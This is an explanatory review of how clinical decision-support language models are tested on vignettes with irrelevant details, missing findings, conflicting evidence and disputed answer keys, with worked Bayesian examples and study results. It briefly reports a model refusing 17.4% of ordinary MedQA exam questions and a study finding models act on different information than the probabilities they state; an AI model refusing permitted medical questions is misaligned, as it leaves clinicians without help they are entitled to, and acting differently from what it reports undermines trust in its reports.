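# Testing clinical decision-support language models on cases with noise and uncertainty

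## What clinical vignettes test, and where noise and uncertainty enter

A clinical decision-support language model is a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to read and write) that advises clinicians on diagnosis, testing or treatment. Researchers usually test these models on vignettes, which are short written patient cases followed by a question. Most vignettes come from medical exams, where the case contains every fact the candidate needs and one answer is right. Real patient records usually include irrelevant details, lack results of tests that nobody has ordered yet, and may point to two diseases at once. The right next step also depends on the treatment the patient has already had. A high exam score therefore does not show how well a model would do on a hospital ward, and some researchers now build test cases that include these features.

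The review *A roadmap for medical large language models* describes clinical decision support as help with pulling together patient information and with diagnostic reasoning, while the judgment stays with the clinician. US law uses a similar idea when it exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device. The criteria quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy include that the software must support or make recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and that the professional must be able to independently review the basis for those recommendations. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives examples of software that does and does not qualify for the exemption.

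Some of these systems are narrow. In *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied one that recommends antibiotics and doses for hospital patients with pneumonia. Others are general chatbots that doctors have started to use. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainees in general practice described asking language models for a second opinion or a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Which type gives better advice is unsettled. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinicians rated a specialised tool above three leading general models, but an earlier comparison found the opposite.

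### What an exam item consists of

An item is one vignette with its question, answer format and scoring rule. NBME, the organisation that writes the US medical licensing exam, gives the standard template in its *Item-Writing Guide* (2021). The vignette gives the patient's age and sex, the place of care, the symptom and how long it has lasted, then the history, examination, test results and any treatment so far. A question follows, such as which diagnosis is most likely, and then a list of options. The answer key marks one option as correct, and papers often call the others "distractors".

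One sample item in the guide describes a 32-year-old man whose limbs have grown weaker over four days, ten days after a respiratory infection. He has no reflexes, but his sensation is intact. The correct answer, or key, is Guillain-Barré syndrome, an immune attack on the nerves, and the wrong options are four other diseases of the nerves, brain or muscles. NBME points out that these four are not wholly wrong, because experts would consider each somewhat likely, though less likely than the key. The key is therefore only the most likely diagnosis, and the item would still be sound if a real man with these findings turned out to have polio.

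MedQA is the best-known collection of such items for testing language models. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, gathered 12,723 English-language questions from real and mock US licensing exams and reserved 1,273 of them for testing. They deleted one wrong option at random from each question, leaving four, so blind guessing scores about 25%. In one example, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination after unprotected sex on holiday, white cells in his urine and a negative urine culture, and the correct answer is chlamydia. The vignette also mentions his insulin pump and his mother's rheumatoid arthritis. Neither affects the answer, though the arthritis may make lupus, one of the wrong options, slightly more appealing.

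The best method that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 got 36.7% of the English MedQA test questions right. GPT-4 reached 86.1% in 2023. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026, and the best two scored 94.7%, against 87% for human experts and a pass mark of 60%. A month later, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) measured 96.86% for GPT-6.1 Sol. At scores this high, the test hardly separates the leading models, and how refusals are counted can matter more than medical ability. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 was right on 96.6% of the MedQA questions it answered, but it refused 17.4% of the questions, so its score over the whole set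 was 79.7%.

What does a score of 95% measure? Nananukul and Kejriwal distinguish three ways to arrive at a right answer: a model may reason through the case, recognise the answer among the options, or remember the question from its training data. To test for recognition they hid the options on MedQA and two similar question sets, and mean accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of that fall may belong to the questions. NBME asks its writers to make every item answerable with the options covered, and questions from other sources need not meet that rule. To test for memory they showed the models only the options and asked for the question. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions closely enough to count as a match. Yet for every model, the largest group of questions was the one it answered correctly and could not reconstruct, so memory probably does not explain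 most of the score. (A failed reconstruction does not prove that the model never saw the question.)

Many benchmark questions involve little reasoning. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, trained a classifier to separate questions that need several steps of reasoning from those that need one remembered fact. Across eleven biomedical question sets, it put only 32.8% of the questions in the reasoning group.

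### Two assumptions behind the format

Exam items rely on the assumptions that every needed fact is present and that the correct answer is among the options. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls these assumptions idealised and notes that they often don't hold in medicine. Freyer and colleagues list both among the limitations of their MedQA study, because a patient's records may not settle a decision and clinicians are not given four options to choose from.

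Exam writers build these assumptions in on purpose. NBME wants the vignette and question to include "all relevant facts" and wants the patients in them to tell the truth. NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the US, asks writers in its *Checklist For Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2020) to leave out irrelevant information that may mislead the candidate. Boston University's *Best Practice MCQ* (2025) lists excessive detail as a common pitfall and advises against "none of the above" as an option. This is sensible for an exam, because the examiner wants to know whether a student has learned the medicine, and a misleading detail or missing result would make the score a less accurate measure of that. The assumptions become a problem when someone uses the same score to predict performance on patients.

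Vignettes were never completely separate from real cases. In an older edition of its guide, NBME allowed "window dressing" (incidental findings) but ruled out "red herrings" (details meant to lead the candidate astray), while conceding that real patients often have them. Both editions report a small experiment that tested senior medical students on one fact about childhood kidney disease, using three versions of a question. The first named the syndrome, the second gave a short vignette with some of the findings already interpreted, and the third gave a longer vignette with rawer findings. Among the top fifth of students, 99%, 98% and 98% chose the correct answer, compared with 90%, 82% and 66% of the bottom fifth. The disease and the answer options were the same each time, so the drop among the weaker students came from difficulty extracting the problem from the description.

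MedQA does not fully meet the first assumption. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 of the 1,273 test questions as possibly missing an image and rescored every model without them. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. GPT-6.1 Sol had answered 104 of the 108 correctly without an image, a count calculated here from their percentages. They did not check which questions needed the image, so it is unclear whether most of the images were unnecessary or the model reached the keyed answers some other way.

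### Four departures from the exam format

The simplest change to a case is to add irrelevant information, which clinicians routinely have to filter out. A distracting statement is a sentence in the case that should not change the answer, such as the one about the insulin pump above.

A test writer can also remove facts from a vignette. A fact is a decisive finding if removing or altering it changes the correct answer. Without it, the right response may be to give a different diagnosis, request a test, or not commit to a diagnosis.

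Conflicting findings are facts in one case that point to different diagnoses or treatments, even though all of them may be accurate. For example, a patient can have a fever that suggests infection and swollen ankles that suggest heart failure, and the reader has to weigh one against the other.

The last departure is treatment-history dependence, which an item has when its correct answer changes with what the patient has already received and how they responded. Such dependence is common in prescribing. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RxEval*, used a large public database of hospital records to compare the sets of drugs that doctors ordered at different moments of the same hospital stay. The average overlap, counted as shared drugs divided by all drugs in either set, was 0.054. A doctor may order a different drug because the patient did not respond to the first, and a vignette that stops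 at the first visit cannot test that decision.

These changes make a case harder for different reasons, and the difference governs how to read a drop in accuracy. Imagine a perfect reader, who takes in every sentence, knows all the relevant medicine and weighs it correctly. Distracting statements are noise in the text, and they cost this reader nothing. If a model's accuracy falls when they go in, the fault lies with the model. A missing blood result is another matter, because the perfect reader is now less sure too, and some fall in accuracy is what ought to happen. Conflicting findings usually leave real uncertainty as well. Treatment history need not: the perfect reader may be just as certain as before, of a different answer. (Usage varies between papers. Guo and colleagues also speak of noise when they add plausible wrong options to the list, which changes the choice on offer and leaves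 the patient's story alone.)

### Measuring the uncertainty that remains

Probability theory expresses the perfect reader's uncertainty as a number. In an invented case, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, a 68-year-old arrives at hospital with fever, cough and breathlessness. The doctor has narrowed the cause to pneumonia or heart failure and assumes it is exactly one of them, although real patients can have both. Based on age and symptoms, the doctor puts the probability of pneumonia at 40%. This is the prior, the probability before the next piece of evidence. The chest X-ray then shows a shadow on one lung.

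How far the shadow should move the doctor depends on its likelihood ratio: how often the finding occurs in patients with pneumonia, divided by how often it occurs in patients with heart failure. Say it appears in 60% of the first group and 12% of the second. The ratio is 5. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, is at its simplest when one works in odds, the probability of a thing divided by the probability of its alternative:

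posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of pneumonia are 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 5 gives posterior odds of 3.3. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, so 3.3 / 4.3 gives about 77%. Counting patients gives the same result. Of 1,000 such patients, 400 have pneumonia, and 240 of those show a shadow. The other 600 have heart failure, and 72 of those show a shadow. Of the 312 patients with a shadow, 240, or 77%, have pneumonia.

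Most of the departures can be expressed directly in this arithmetic. A distracting statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds. Without the film, the probability drops back to 40% and heart failure becomes the better answer, so the shadow is a decisive finding. A conflicting finding has a ratio below 1, and a ratio of 0.2 would exactly cancel the effect of the shadow. Treatment history can also be evidence if the patient has not improved on an antibiotic, but it can also change which drug to give without changing the diagnosis.

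Multiplying the ratios for several findings is valid only if the findings are independent of one another within each diagnosis. Among patients with pneumonia, those with a shadow must be no more likely to have the second finding than those without, and the same must hold among patients with heart failure. Suppose the doctor also hears crackles over the same part of the lung, and that crackles on their own have a ratio of 3. Simple multiplication raises the odds to 10 and the probability to 91%. But one patch of infected lung may well produce both the shadow and the crackles, so the doctor needs the ratio for crackles among patients who already have a shadow. If that is only 1.2, the odds are 4 and the probability is 80%. A second note that only repeats the film report has a ratio of 1, regardless of its length. A test writer who ignores this dependence between findings will compute an answer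 key that is too confident.

### Right decisions and right outcomes

At 77%, pneumonia is the best diagnosis the doctor can give. It will also be wrong for 23 of every 100 patients who look like this one. The error in those 23 cases is no evidence of bad reasoning, since nothing available at the time would have told them apart from the other 77. (Whether to treat for pneumonia is a further question, which depends on the harm each mistake would do.)

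The choice of answer key therefore changes what a score means. Suppose a test contains many patients like this one. If the key is the diagnosis that later tests confirmed, the perfect reader scores about 77%, and we should suspect that a model scoring 95% has seen the answers. If the key is the most likely diagnosis given the text, the perfect reader scores 100%. Exam items use the second kind of key, which works as long as experts agree on how to rank the diagnoses.

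Correct answers can mislead in the same way. A coin toss between the two diagnoses is right half the time. A model that answers "pneumonia" whenever a case contains the word "cough" gets this item right every time without using the film, and this item alone can't reveal the fault. If the tester removes the film and asks again, the better answer becomes heart failure, but the model still answers "pneumonia", which exposes the fault.

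## Setting the correct answer when experts disagree

The test writer can set the correct answer, such as "pneumonia" for the 68-year-old with the shadow on the X-ray, in four ways. The writer can copy the diagnosis from the patient's chart, ask a few experts to agree on one, have a larger panel answer separately and keep every vote, or create a fictional patient from known probabilities and compute the answer. Researchers have tested language models against all four kinds of answer key, and a response that is right under one can be wrong under another.

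### Decisions recorded in the chart

Charts are the easiest source of correct answers to obtain, because hospitals already hold millions of them. *EHRBench* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2026) draws 960,067 items from the coded parts of hospital records, which list diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. The model must identify another condition the patient has, choose a fitting treatment, or predict which diagnosis will appear at the next hospital visit.

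A medical language model first reads the events of one visit and picks out two that belong together. In the paper's example, these are high blood sugar and insulin. The software then checks a medical knowledge base to confirm that insulin treats high blood sugar. The language model proposes other drugs as wrong options, a filter removes the unsuitable ones, and a fixed procedure writes the question. In the example, the wrong options are magnesium sulfate, ceftriaxone and furosemide.

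The knowledge base lookup catches relations that the language model made up, but it only confirms that insulin treats high blood sugar in general. The chart only shows that a doctor prescribed it. Neither proves that this patient needed insulin that day. This hardly matters when the alternative answer is magnesium sulfate, but it matters a lot when the alternatives are reasonable. Suppose a doctor gave the 68-year-old one antibiotic when another would have been better. The knowledge base would confirm that the first one treats pneumonia, and a model that chose the better drug would be marked wrong.

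Recorded diagnoses have the same problem. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia in all 312 of the earlier patients with a shadow will be correct for 240 and wrong for 72, but every chart will list pneumonia unless a later test corrects it. If none are corrected, a model that repeats the doctor's diagnoses will score 100% against the charts, including the 72 wrong ones.

The timing of recorded diagnoses is also unreliable. Xie and colleagues group events by visit instead of relying on exact times because, they note, many diagnoses enter the record as billing codes at discharge. An answer key taken from such a code may depend on a test result that arrived days after the decision in the question.

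In *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) used charts from 3,437 emergency patients, including the doctors' notes. The best model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, gave the exact diagnosis code in the chart for 39.9% of cases and a code from the right clinical category for 45.1%. They conclude from the first figure that every model gets the diagnosis wrong more than half the time. That is too strong, because two codes can describe much the same illness and the recorded code may be wrong.

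Mehandru and colleagues also asked where each patient went next, and the best score was 71.5%. The ten possible answers include leaving against medical advice, leaving before being seen, and dying. Doctors don't choose these outcomes, so a model that recommends admission for a patient who then walks out has made no clinical error, even though its answer doesn't match the key. The researchers note that their benchmark also leaves out free beds, staffing and hospital protocols. All of these can influence whether a doctor admits someone, so the correct answer may depend on facts the model isn't given.

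Charts are more reliable for events than for decisions. Whether a blood culture grew bacteria doesn't depend on what the doctor believed. But a recorded outcome does depend on the treatment the patient received. If someone on a blood thinner never has a stroke, the chart can't show whether they would have had one without the drug.

### One answer agreed by experts

Mehandru and colleagues built a second test in which the experts who set the correct answers saw only the text the model sees. Emergency physicians wrote 194 cases from real notes. Each case has three to five candidate diagnoses, and the findings are given in steps. At each step, two attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) separately rated how the new finding changed the likelihood of a diagnosis, from -2 to +2, and a third settled their disagreements.

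The two physicians gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so the third had to decide nearly half of the ratings in the answer key. If the third always sided with one of the other two, the first two would match the final key on an average of about 76% of ratings (52.6% plus half of the remaining 47.4%), even though their own ratings helped determine it. A model that scored 76% against this key would be doing as well as those two physicians. The key also does not show which ratings the first two agreed on and which the third decided.

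This makes agreement between doctors a better yardstick than 100%. The two physicians' final rankings of the diagnoses had a correlation of 0.766, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best of eight models, GPT-5.2, had a correlation of 0.634 with the agreed ranking, which rose to 0.842 when the model also received the physicians' written reasons for every step. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models don't merely lack medical knowledge but also have trouble organising and updating their beliefs. That inference is weaker because the reasons reveal so much about the ranking. One sample reason, for example, ends by calling a diagnosis the least likely on the list. The researchers concede that the reasons may help partly by directing attention to the relevant diagnosis.

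A single agreed answer also treats every departure from it as equally bad. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* (2026) compared 160 chatbot answers with the majority view of a group of experts. Reviewers found no safety concern in 19 of the 68 answers that differed from the majority. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (2026), models matched the first choice of an international breast cancer panel on 54% to 64% of questions. Agreement was 77% to 89% when the comparison allowed for the top two choices and left out questions with only two options, so many of the apparent errors were close to the panel's answer.

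### Keeping every vote

The scale from -2 to +2 comes from the script concordance test, which medical educators use to examine reasoning in cases where experts differ. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) explain how to build one in *Script Concordance Tests*. The examinee reads a short case that leaves at least two diagnoses or treatments open, then receives a hypothesis and a new finding, and rates how the finding affects the hypothesis. A rating of 0 means that the finding makes no difference, not that the examinee doesn't know.

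Take the 68-year-old again, with the shadow already on the film. The hypothesis is pneumonia, and the new finding is crackles over the same part of the lung. Ten doctors answer separately: six choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. The scoring rule is

credit = votes for the chosen rating ÷ votes for the most popular rating

An examinee who chooses +1 gets 6/6, or 1. Choosing +2 earns 3/6, or 0.5, and choosing 0 earns 1/6, or 0.17. The other two ratings earn nothing. The final score is the average credit over all questions, times 100.

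Under this rule, even a qualified doctor won't score 100%. A doctor who answers the way the panel does, choosing +1 six times in ten and so on, averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 77%. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of doctors who took the same test.

Fournier and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 panellists, with at least 15 for an important exam. The panellists should have broad experience in the field and take the test alone, under the same conditions as the examinees. The questions within a case should be independent, so that the examinee considers each new finding without the earlier ones. Mehandru and colleagues deliberately broke this rule because findings in an emergency department accumulate. For diagnosis, Fournier and colleagues suggest a scale with labels from "very unlikely" at -2 to "very likely" at +2, with "more likely" at +1.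 Some of these labels describe the final probability and others describe a change in it, and a test writer should use only one kind.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 750 of these questions from ten datasets. Nine of the datasets were previously unreleased, so the models were less likely to have seen the answers. The study compared the models' responses with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8%, o1-preview 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%.

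The version published in *NEJM AI* covered ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of that version, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, while DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. Models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

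Models trained to reason at length chose the extreme ratings, -2 and +2, too often and failed to recognise findings that should have changed nothing (a rating of 0). McCoy and colleagues call this overconfidence, but it may not be a general effect of reasoning. In the *ER-Reason* cases, the number of ratings other than 0 rose from 418 to 737 with extended reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but fell slightly for GPT-5.2, from 354 to 323.

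### Is agreement with a panel the same as being right?

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) raise a technical objection to the scoring rule in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*. They found that answers at the ends of the scale earn less credit on average than answers in the middle, so cautious answering raises a candidate's score regardless of medical skill. In one exam they reanalysed, a candidate who chose 0, the midpoint, for every question would have outscored most of the real candidates. They concluded that this kind of scoring should not be recommended.

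Some of the test's supporters accept part of this. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) simulated answering 0 to every question on other data and got scores 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations below the average, still well above random guessing. They propose limiting the number of questions where the panel's most common answer is 0. In one dataset, keeping these below 10% of the test lowered the all-0 score to two standard deviations below the average examinee's. But these are the questions that test whether a model can recognise an irrelevant finding, so limiting them removes something valuable from an assessment of language models.

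Some of the gap between models and doctors in McCoy's study could therefore come from answering style. The finding that -2 and +2 were overused still holds, because it comes from counting answers, not from the credit rule. Mehandru and colleagues used weighted kappa, which avoids this problem. It measures agreement beyond chance and penalises a one-step miss a quarter as much as a four-step miss. A model that always answers 0 gets a kappa of zero. The eight models they tested scored between 0.54 and 0.69.

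A more serious objection is that the panel can be wrong. In the invented case, crackles add almost no new evidence once the doctor has seen the shadow, so the most sensible rating is 0. Nine of the ten panellists counted the same evidence twice. A model that correctly answers 0 therefore gets only 0.17 of a point, as does the one panellist who chose that rating.

Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2013) reply in *Script concordance testing* that these questions have no single correct answer. They treat the most popular rating as the best available reasoning and the less popular ones as differences of interpretation that may still have clinical value. They also point out that scores rise with training. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* by Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), students averaged 51.6, residents 71.2 and specialists 76.7. *Construct validity of script concordance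 testing* found a smaller difference in general practice, with 70.4 for 13 practitioners and 64.9 for 105 students.

I think the reply is only partly convincing. The rise in scores with training is good evidence that the test measures something doctors learn and that the panel's votes aren't just noise. But doctors also learn each other's habits, and a shared mistake would produce the same rise. An answer key based on a panel's votes can therefore show that a model reasons differently from experienced doctors, but not which of them is right. This limitation matters more as models improve.

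### Graded answers in psychiatry

Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, extended the graded key from single findings to whole decisions. Their dataset, MENTAT, has 203 five-option psychiatric questions, which practising US clinicians wrote without help from language models. The 146 questions on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring each have one correct answer, which one clinician proposed and another checked. The other 57 are deliberately ambiguous and cover triage (how urgently a patient needs care, and where) and documentation, such as summaries and billing.

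For the ambiguous questions, eight clinicians rated how valid each option was, from 0 to 100. The team collected 657 sets of ratings, or about 11.5 per question. With only eight raters, some must have rated the same question more than once, so the ratings are not all independent.

The next step turns the ratings into comparisons. If a clinician rates one option above another, the first wins that pairing. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from their wins and losses, then gives each option a strength β such that

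probability that option i beats option j = e^βi ÷ (e^βi + e^βj)

Suppose the question is what to do with the 68-year-old, and the strengths are 1 for admission, 0 for overnight observation and -1 for sending the patient home. Admission beats observation with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. Dividing each e^β by the sum of all three gives a graded key of 67% for admission, 24% for observation and 9% for home. MENTAT's version also adjusts for clinicians who are unusually strict or lenient. Finally, one expert sets any plainly wrong option to zero and rescales the rest. If sending the patient home were plainly wrong, the key would become 73% for admission and 27% for observation.

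This discards some of the information in the clinicians' ratings. Ratings of 95 and 90 count the same as ratings of 95 and 5, because the model uses only their order. And since the shares must add up to 100%, two excellent options can receive the same shares as two mediocre ones.

The table gives average accuracy for all 21 models and for the OpenAI and Anthropic models alone. Random guessing would score 0.20.

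| Task | All models | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Treatment | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Monitoring | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Triage | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Documentation | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that models struggle with ambiguous tasks. This may well be true of the models they tested, which include GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the accuracy scores can't establish it. Accuracy credits only one option, so a model that picks the panel's close second choice scores zero, and the graded key goes unused. The team chose accuracy because it couldn't see the probabilities that most closed models assign to each option. Knowing how often a single clinician picks the panel's favourite would help in interpreting a score of 0.48 on triage.

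It is also unclear how much disagreement a test should keep. Lamparth and colleagues kept every ambiguous question, including some where the raters agreed no better than chance, because they wanted to capture disagreement. Fournier and colleagues regard very wide disagreement as measurement error and advise against questions that produce it. Both can be right, since clinicians may differ because the decision is close or because the question is badly written. The ratings alone don't show which, but MENTAT let raters flag problems with a question in comments, which helps identify the cause.

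One MENTAT result depends less on whether the answer key is correct. MENTAT varied details such as the patient's gender where they had no bearing on the decision. On the monitoring questions, average accuracy was 0.81 for male patients and 0.71 for female patients. Both versions share the same key, so errors in the key can't easily explain the difference.

### Patients drawn from known probabilities

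The last method starts with the probabilities and derives a patient case from them. The table below completes the invented case with figures consistent with the earlier ones.

| | Pneumonia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 40% | 60% |
| Shadow on the film | 60% | 12% |
| Crackles, if there is a shadow | 72% | 60% |
| Crackles, if there is no shadow | 12% | 10% |

A table like this defines a small Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones that depend on it, together with the probabilities for each variable. Here the disease affects the shadow, and both affect the crackles. To simulate a patient, a computer randomly picks a disease, then whether there is a shadow, then whether there are crackles, using the table's probabilities at each step. The writer then turns the findings into a vignette without revealing the disease.

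Counting patients now gives the correct probability. Of 10,000 patients, 1,728 have pneumonia with both findings and 432 have heart failure with both, so the probability of pneumonia given both findings is 1,728 / 2,160, or 80%. Crackles alone appear in 48% of pneumonia patients and 16% of heart failure patients, a ratio of 3. A model that multiplies the ratios for the two findings will answer 91%. The test marks that answer wrong because it double counts evidence, an error that the panel's key gave credit for.

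DDXPlus, a dataset that Fansi Tchango and colleagues released in 2022, applies this principle to about 1.3 million synthetic patients across 49 diseases. Each record contains the disease that caused the patient's findings and a list of candidate diagnoses with probabilities. A rule-based diagnostic program produced these lists, so the probabilities are estimates rather than exact values like the 80% above.

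When the probabilities are known, evaluators can also distinguish a wrong probability estimate from a wrong decision. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked models for a probability and, in a separate prompt, for a choice of action under stated penalties. The same method can be applied to the invented case, where the probability of pneumonia before the film is 40%. Suppose the penalty is 4 points for failing to treat pneumonia and 1 point for treating someone without it. The expected penalty is then 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points for treating and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points for not treating, so treatment is better by 1 point.

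Suppose a model doesn't treat. If it estimated the probability at 15%, its decision was consistent with its estimate, because with these losses treatment is worthwhile only above 20%. The loss then comes entirely from the estimate. If it correctly estimated 40%, the loss comes entirely from the decision. A model can also estimate 15% and treat anyway, so that the two errors cancel and a test of decisions alone would miss both.

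Sun and colleagues applied this to abstract problems, each with a table of past cases described by up to five yes-or-no features. When the cases had one feature or none, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors if they could reason first. With more features, errors appeared, mainly in the models' probability estimates. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 also made errors in its decisions, choosing the best action only 87% to 90% of the time even when the researchers gave it the probability.

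Their work also shows that a known probability can be open to dispute. They generated the outcomes from the number of features present, but the prompt didn't mention this. When they recomputed the correct probabilities from the particular combination of features, the models' beliefs looked more accurate. Some of the apparent error probably came from a reasonable guess about the unstated rule.

A model may also act on a different probability from the one it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this on simplified diagnosis tasks from four areas of medicine. If a model's stated probability reflects all its information about the patient, then also knowing its choice of action shouldn't improve predictions of the true diagnosis. It did improve them, so the actions reflected slightly more information than the stated probabilities. The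 difference was small for the strongest models.

These precisely defined cases are less realistic. The invented patient has one of two diseases and a few yes-or-no findings, while a real patient may have both diseases, or a third that nobody has considered. The probabilities also depend on someone's assumptions. If the vignette states them, the item mostly tests arithmetic. If it doesn't, experts may disagree about the numbers just as they disagreed about the answers, and a model with better medical knowledge than the test writer may give a different answer and be marked wrong. Failure on such simple problems is therefore stronger evidence against a model than success is in its favor, and Sun and colleagues make a similar point about their own benchmark.

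A test writer can combine the methods by drawing patients from a network and showing the vignettes to a panel of doctors. If the doctors' ratings match the computed answer, that answer is probably correct. If they differ, as with the crackles, either the doctors have counted something twice or the network has the wrong numbers, and the writer should look for data from real patients before using the item.

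## Adding irrelevant information to a case

To test whether a model can ignore irrelevant information, the test writer takes a question with a settled answer and adds a distracting statement to its vignette. Clinicians then confirm that the correct answer has not changed, and the model answers both versions.

For the 68-year-old with the shadow on the X-ray, the correct answer is pneumonia and the wrong option is heart failure. The writer might add, "His neighbour's dog has heart failure." The dog is equally likely to have heart failure whether the man has pneumonia or heart failure, so the sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability of pneumonia stays at 77%. But a model that reacts to the words "heart failure" may switch to the wrong option.

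### Jokes, relatives and pets

In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) built MedDistractQA by adding an irrelevant sentence to MedQA exam questions. For each question, they gave GPT-4o a randomly chosen wrong option and had it write a sentence that used the option's terms but had no clinical value. In one version, the sentence uses a medical word non-literally, as in "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer". In the other, it says that a bystander, such as a relative or a pet, has a medical condition.

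The tests covered 29 models: eight proprietary ones, 18 general open models (whose weights anyone can download) and three open models with extra medical training. Accuracy fell by 2.2 to 17.8 percentage points with the non-literal sentences and by 1.3 to 17.9 points with the bystander sentences. The two types of sentence had similar effects, but proprietary models lost just under 4 points on average, compared with nearly 11 for general open models. Medical training made no significant difference, and neither did an instruction to ignore irrelevant information.

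One of GPT-4o's mistakes suggests why irrelevant information can mislead a model. The question describes a six-year-old boy with painful urination and red urine and asks which kind of virus is responsible. The added sentence is a joke about a mystery novel with a plot "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". GPT-4o chose the single-stranded DNA virus. Its explanation called the joke a hint, while noting that this virus doesn't typically cause urinary infections. That would be a sensible guess in an exam, because exam writers leave out irrelevant details, so an odd remark is probably there for a reason. Reading a real patient's notes this way would be dangerous, but MedDistractQA can't show whether the model would do so, since all of its items are exam questions.

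Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that models lack clinicians' ability to filter out irrelevant information. They did not test any clinicians, so they are assuming that clinicians have this ability. That assumption is fairly safe when the irrelevant information is a joke or a zodiac sign.

Models can lose more points when the added sentence is chosen for how much it misleads. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to write eight sentences for each wrong option, then filtered out any that also pointed to the correct one. It kept the remaining sentence that most increased GPT-OSS-120B's own preference for a wrong answer. Nine other open models, all fairly small, lost 19 to 32 points on each type of sentence, compared with 7 to 13 points on MedDistractQA. Because the *EXCISE* losses come from the worst of up to 24 candidate sentences, they are a poor guide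 to how often ordinary notes would mislead a model.

The position of the irrelevant sentence also affects accuracy. Hong and colleagues usually put it at the end of the case, just before the question. Moving it to the middle or the beginning raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. A test that always uses the same position will therefore overstate or understate how much irrelevant information lowers accuracy.

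### Everyday details and changes of wording

Most irrelevant details in a real conversation don't name a disease. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such details in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, a study from Amazon. They used remarks about patients' hobbies, homes and jobs, which they called red herrings. They took 512 MedQA cases and removed the answer options, so the models had to name the diagnosis themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote ten remarks for each case, and the researchers inserted them at random between the existing sentences. They ran nine open models three times each. No clinicians answered the cases.

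Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, fell from 38.9% to 29.5%. The strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, fell only from 80.9% to 79.4%. Six of the nine drops were statistically significant. The exceptions were the drops for gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma 27B.

Cai and colleagues also ran controls on two of the models. Replacing the remarks with blank space of the same length had almost no effect, so the harm came from what the remarks said, not from the added length. A single remark lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 3.5 points, and five lowered it about as much as ten. Putting all ten in one block did less harm than scattering them. Hong and colleagues found that the same model lost 7 points to one MedDistractQA sentence and 21 to one of their own selected sentences. The question formats differ, but a remark evidently does more harm when it resembles a wrong option.

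A tester can also keep the facts but change how the patient expresses them. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered 208 patient messages in nine ways, including typos, extra blank space, hesitant wording and "colorful" wording with exclamations. They asked GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med for advice, then recorded whether each response recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a test or other resource.

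Models sometimes change their advice even when the message is identical, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which this happened. On average, the alterations changed the advice about managing at home in a further 7.3% of cases. Colorful wording changed it in 12.9% and extra blank space in 6.4%. The alterations also made models about 4 percentage points more likely to recommend home management to patients who needed more care. Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed these effects. Clinicians had supplied reference answers for most of the original messages, but not for the altered ones.

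Some of these alterations are more relevant than others. Blank space has no clinical meaning, but a report that a patient "maybe" had chest pain is weaker evidence than a report that they definitely did, and a careful doctor might also respond to it differently.

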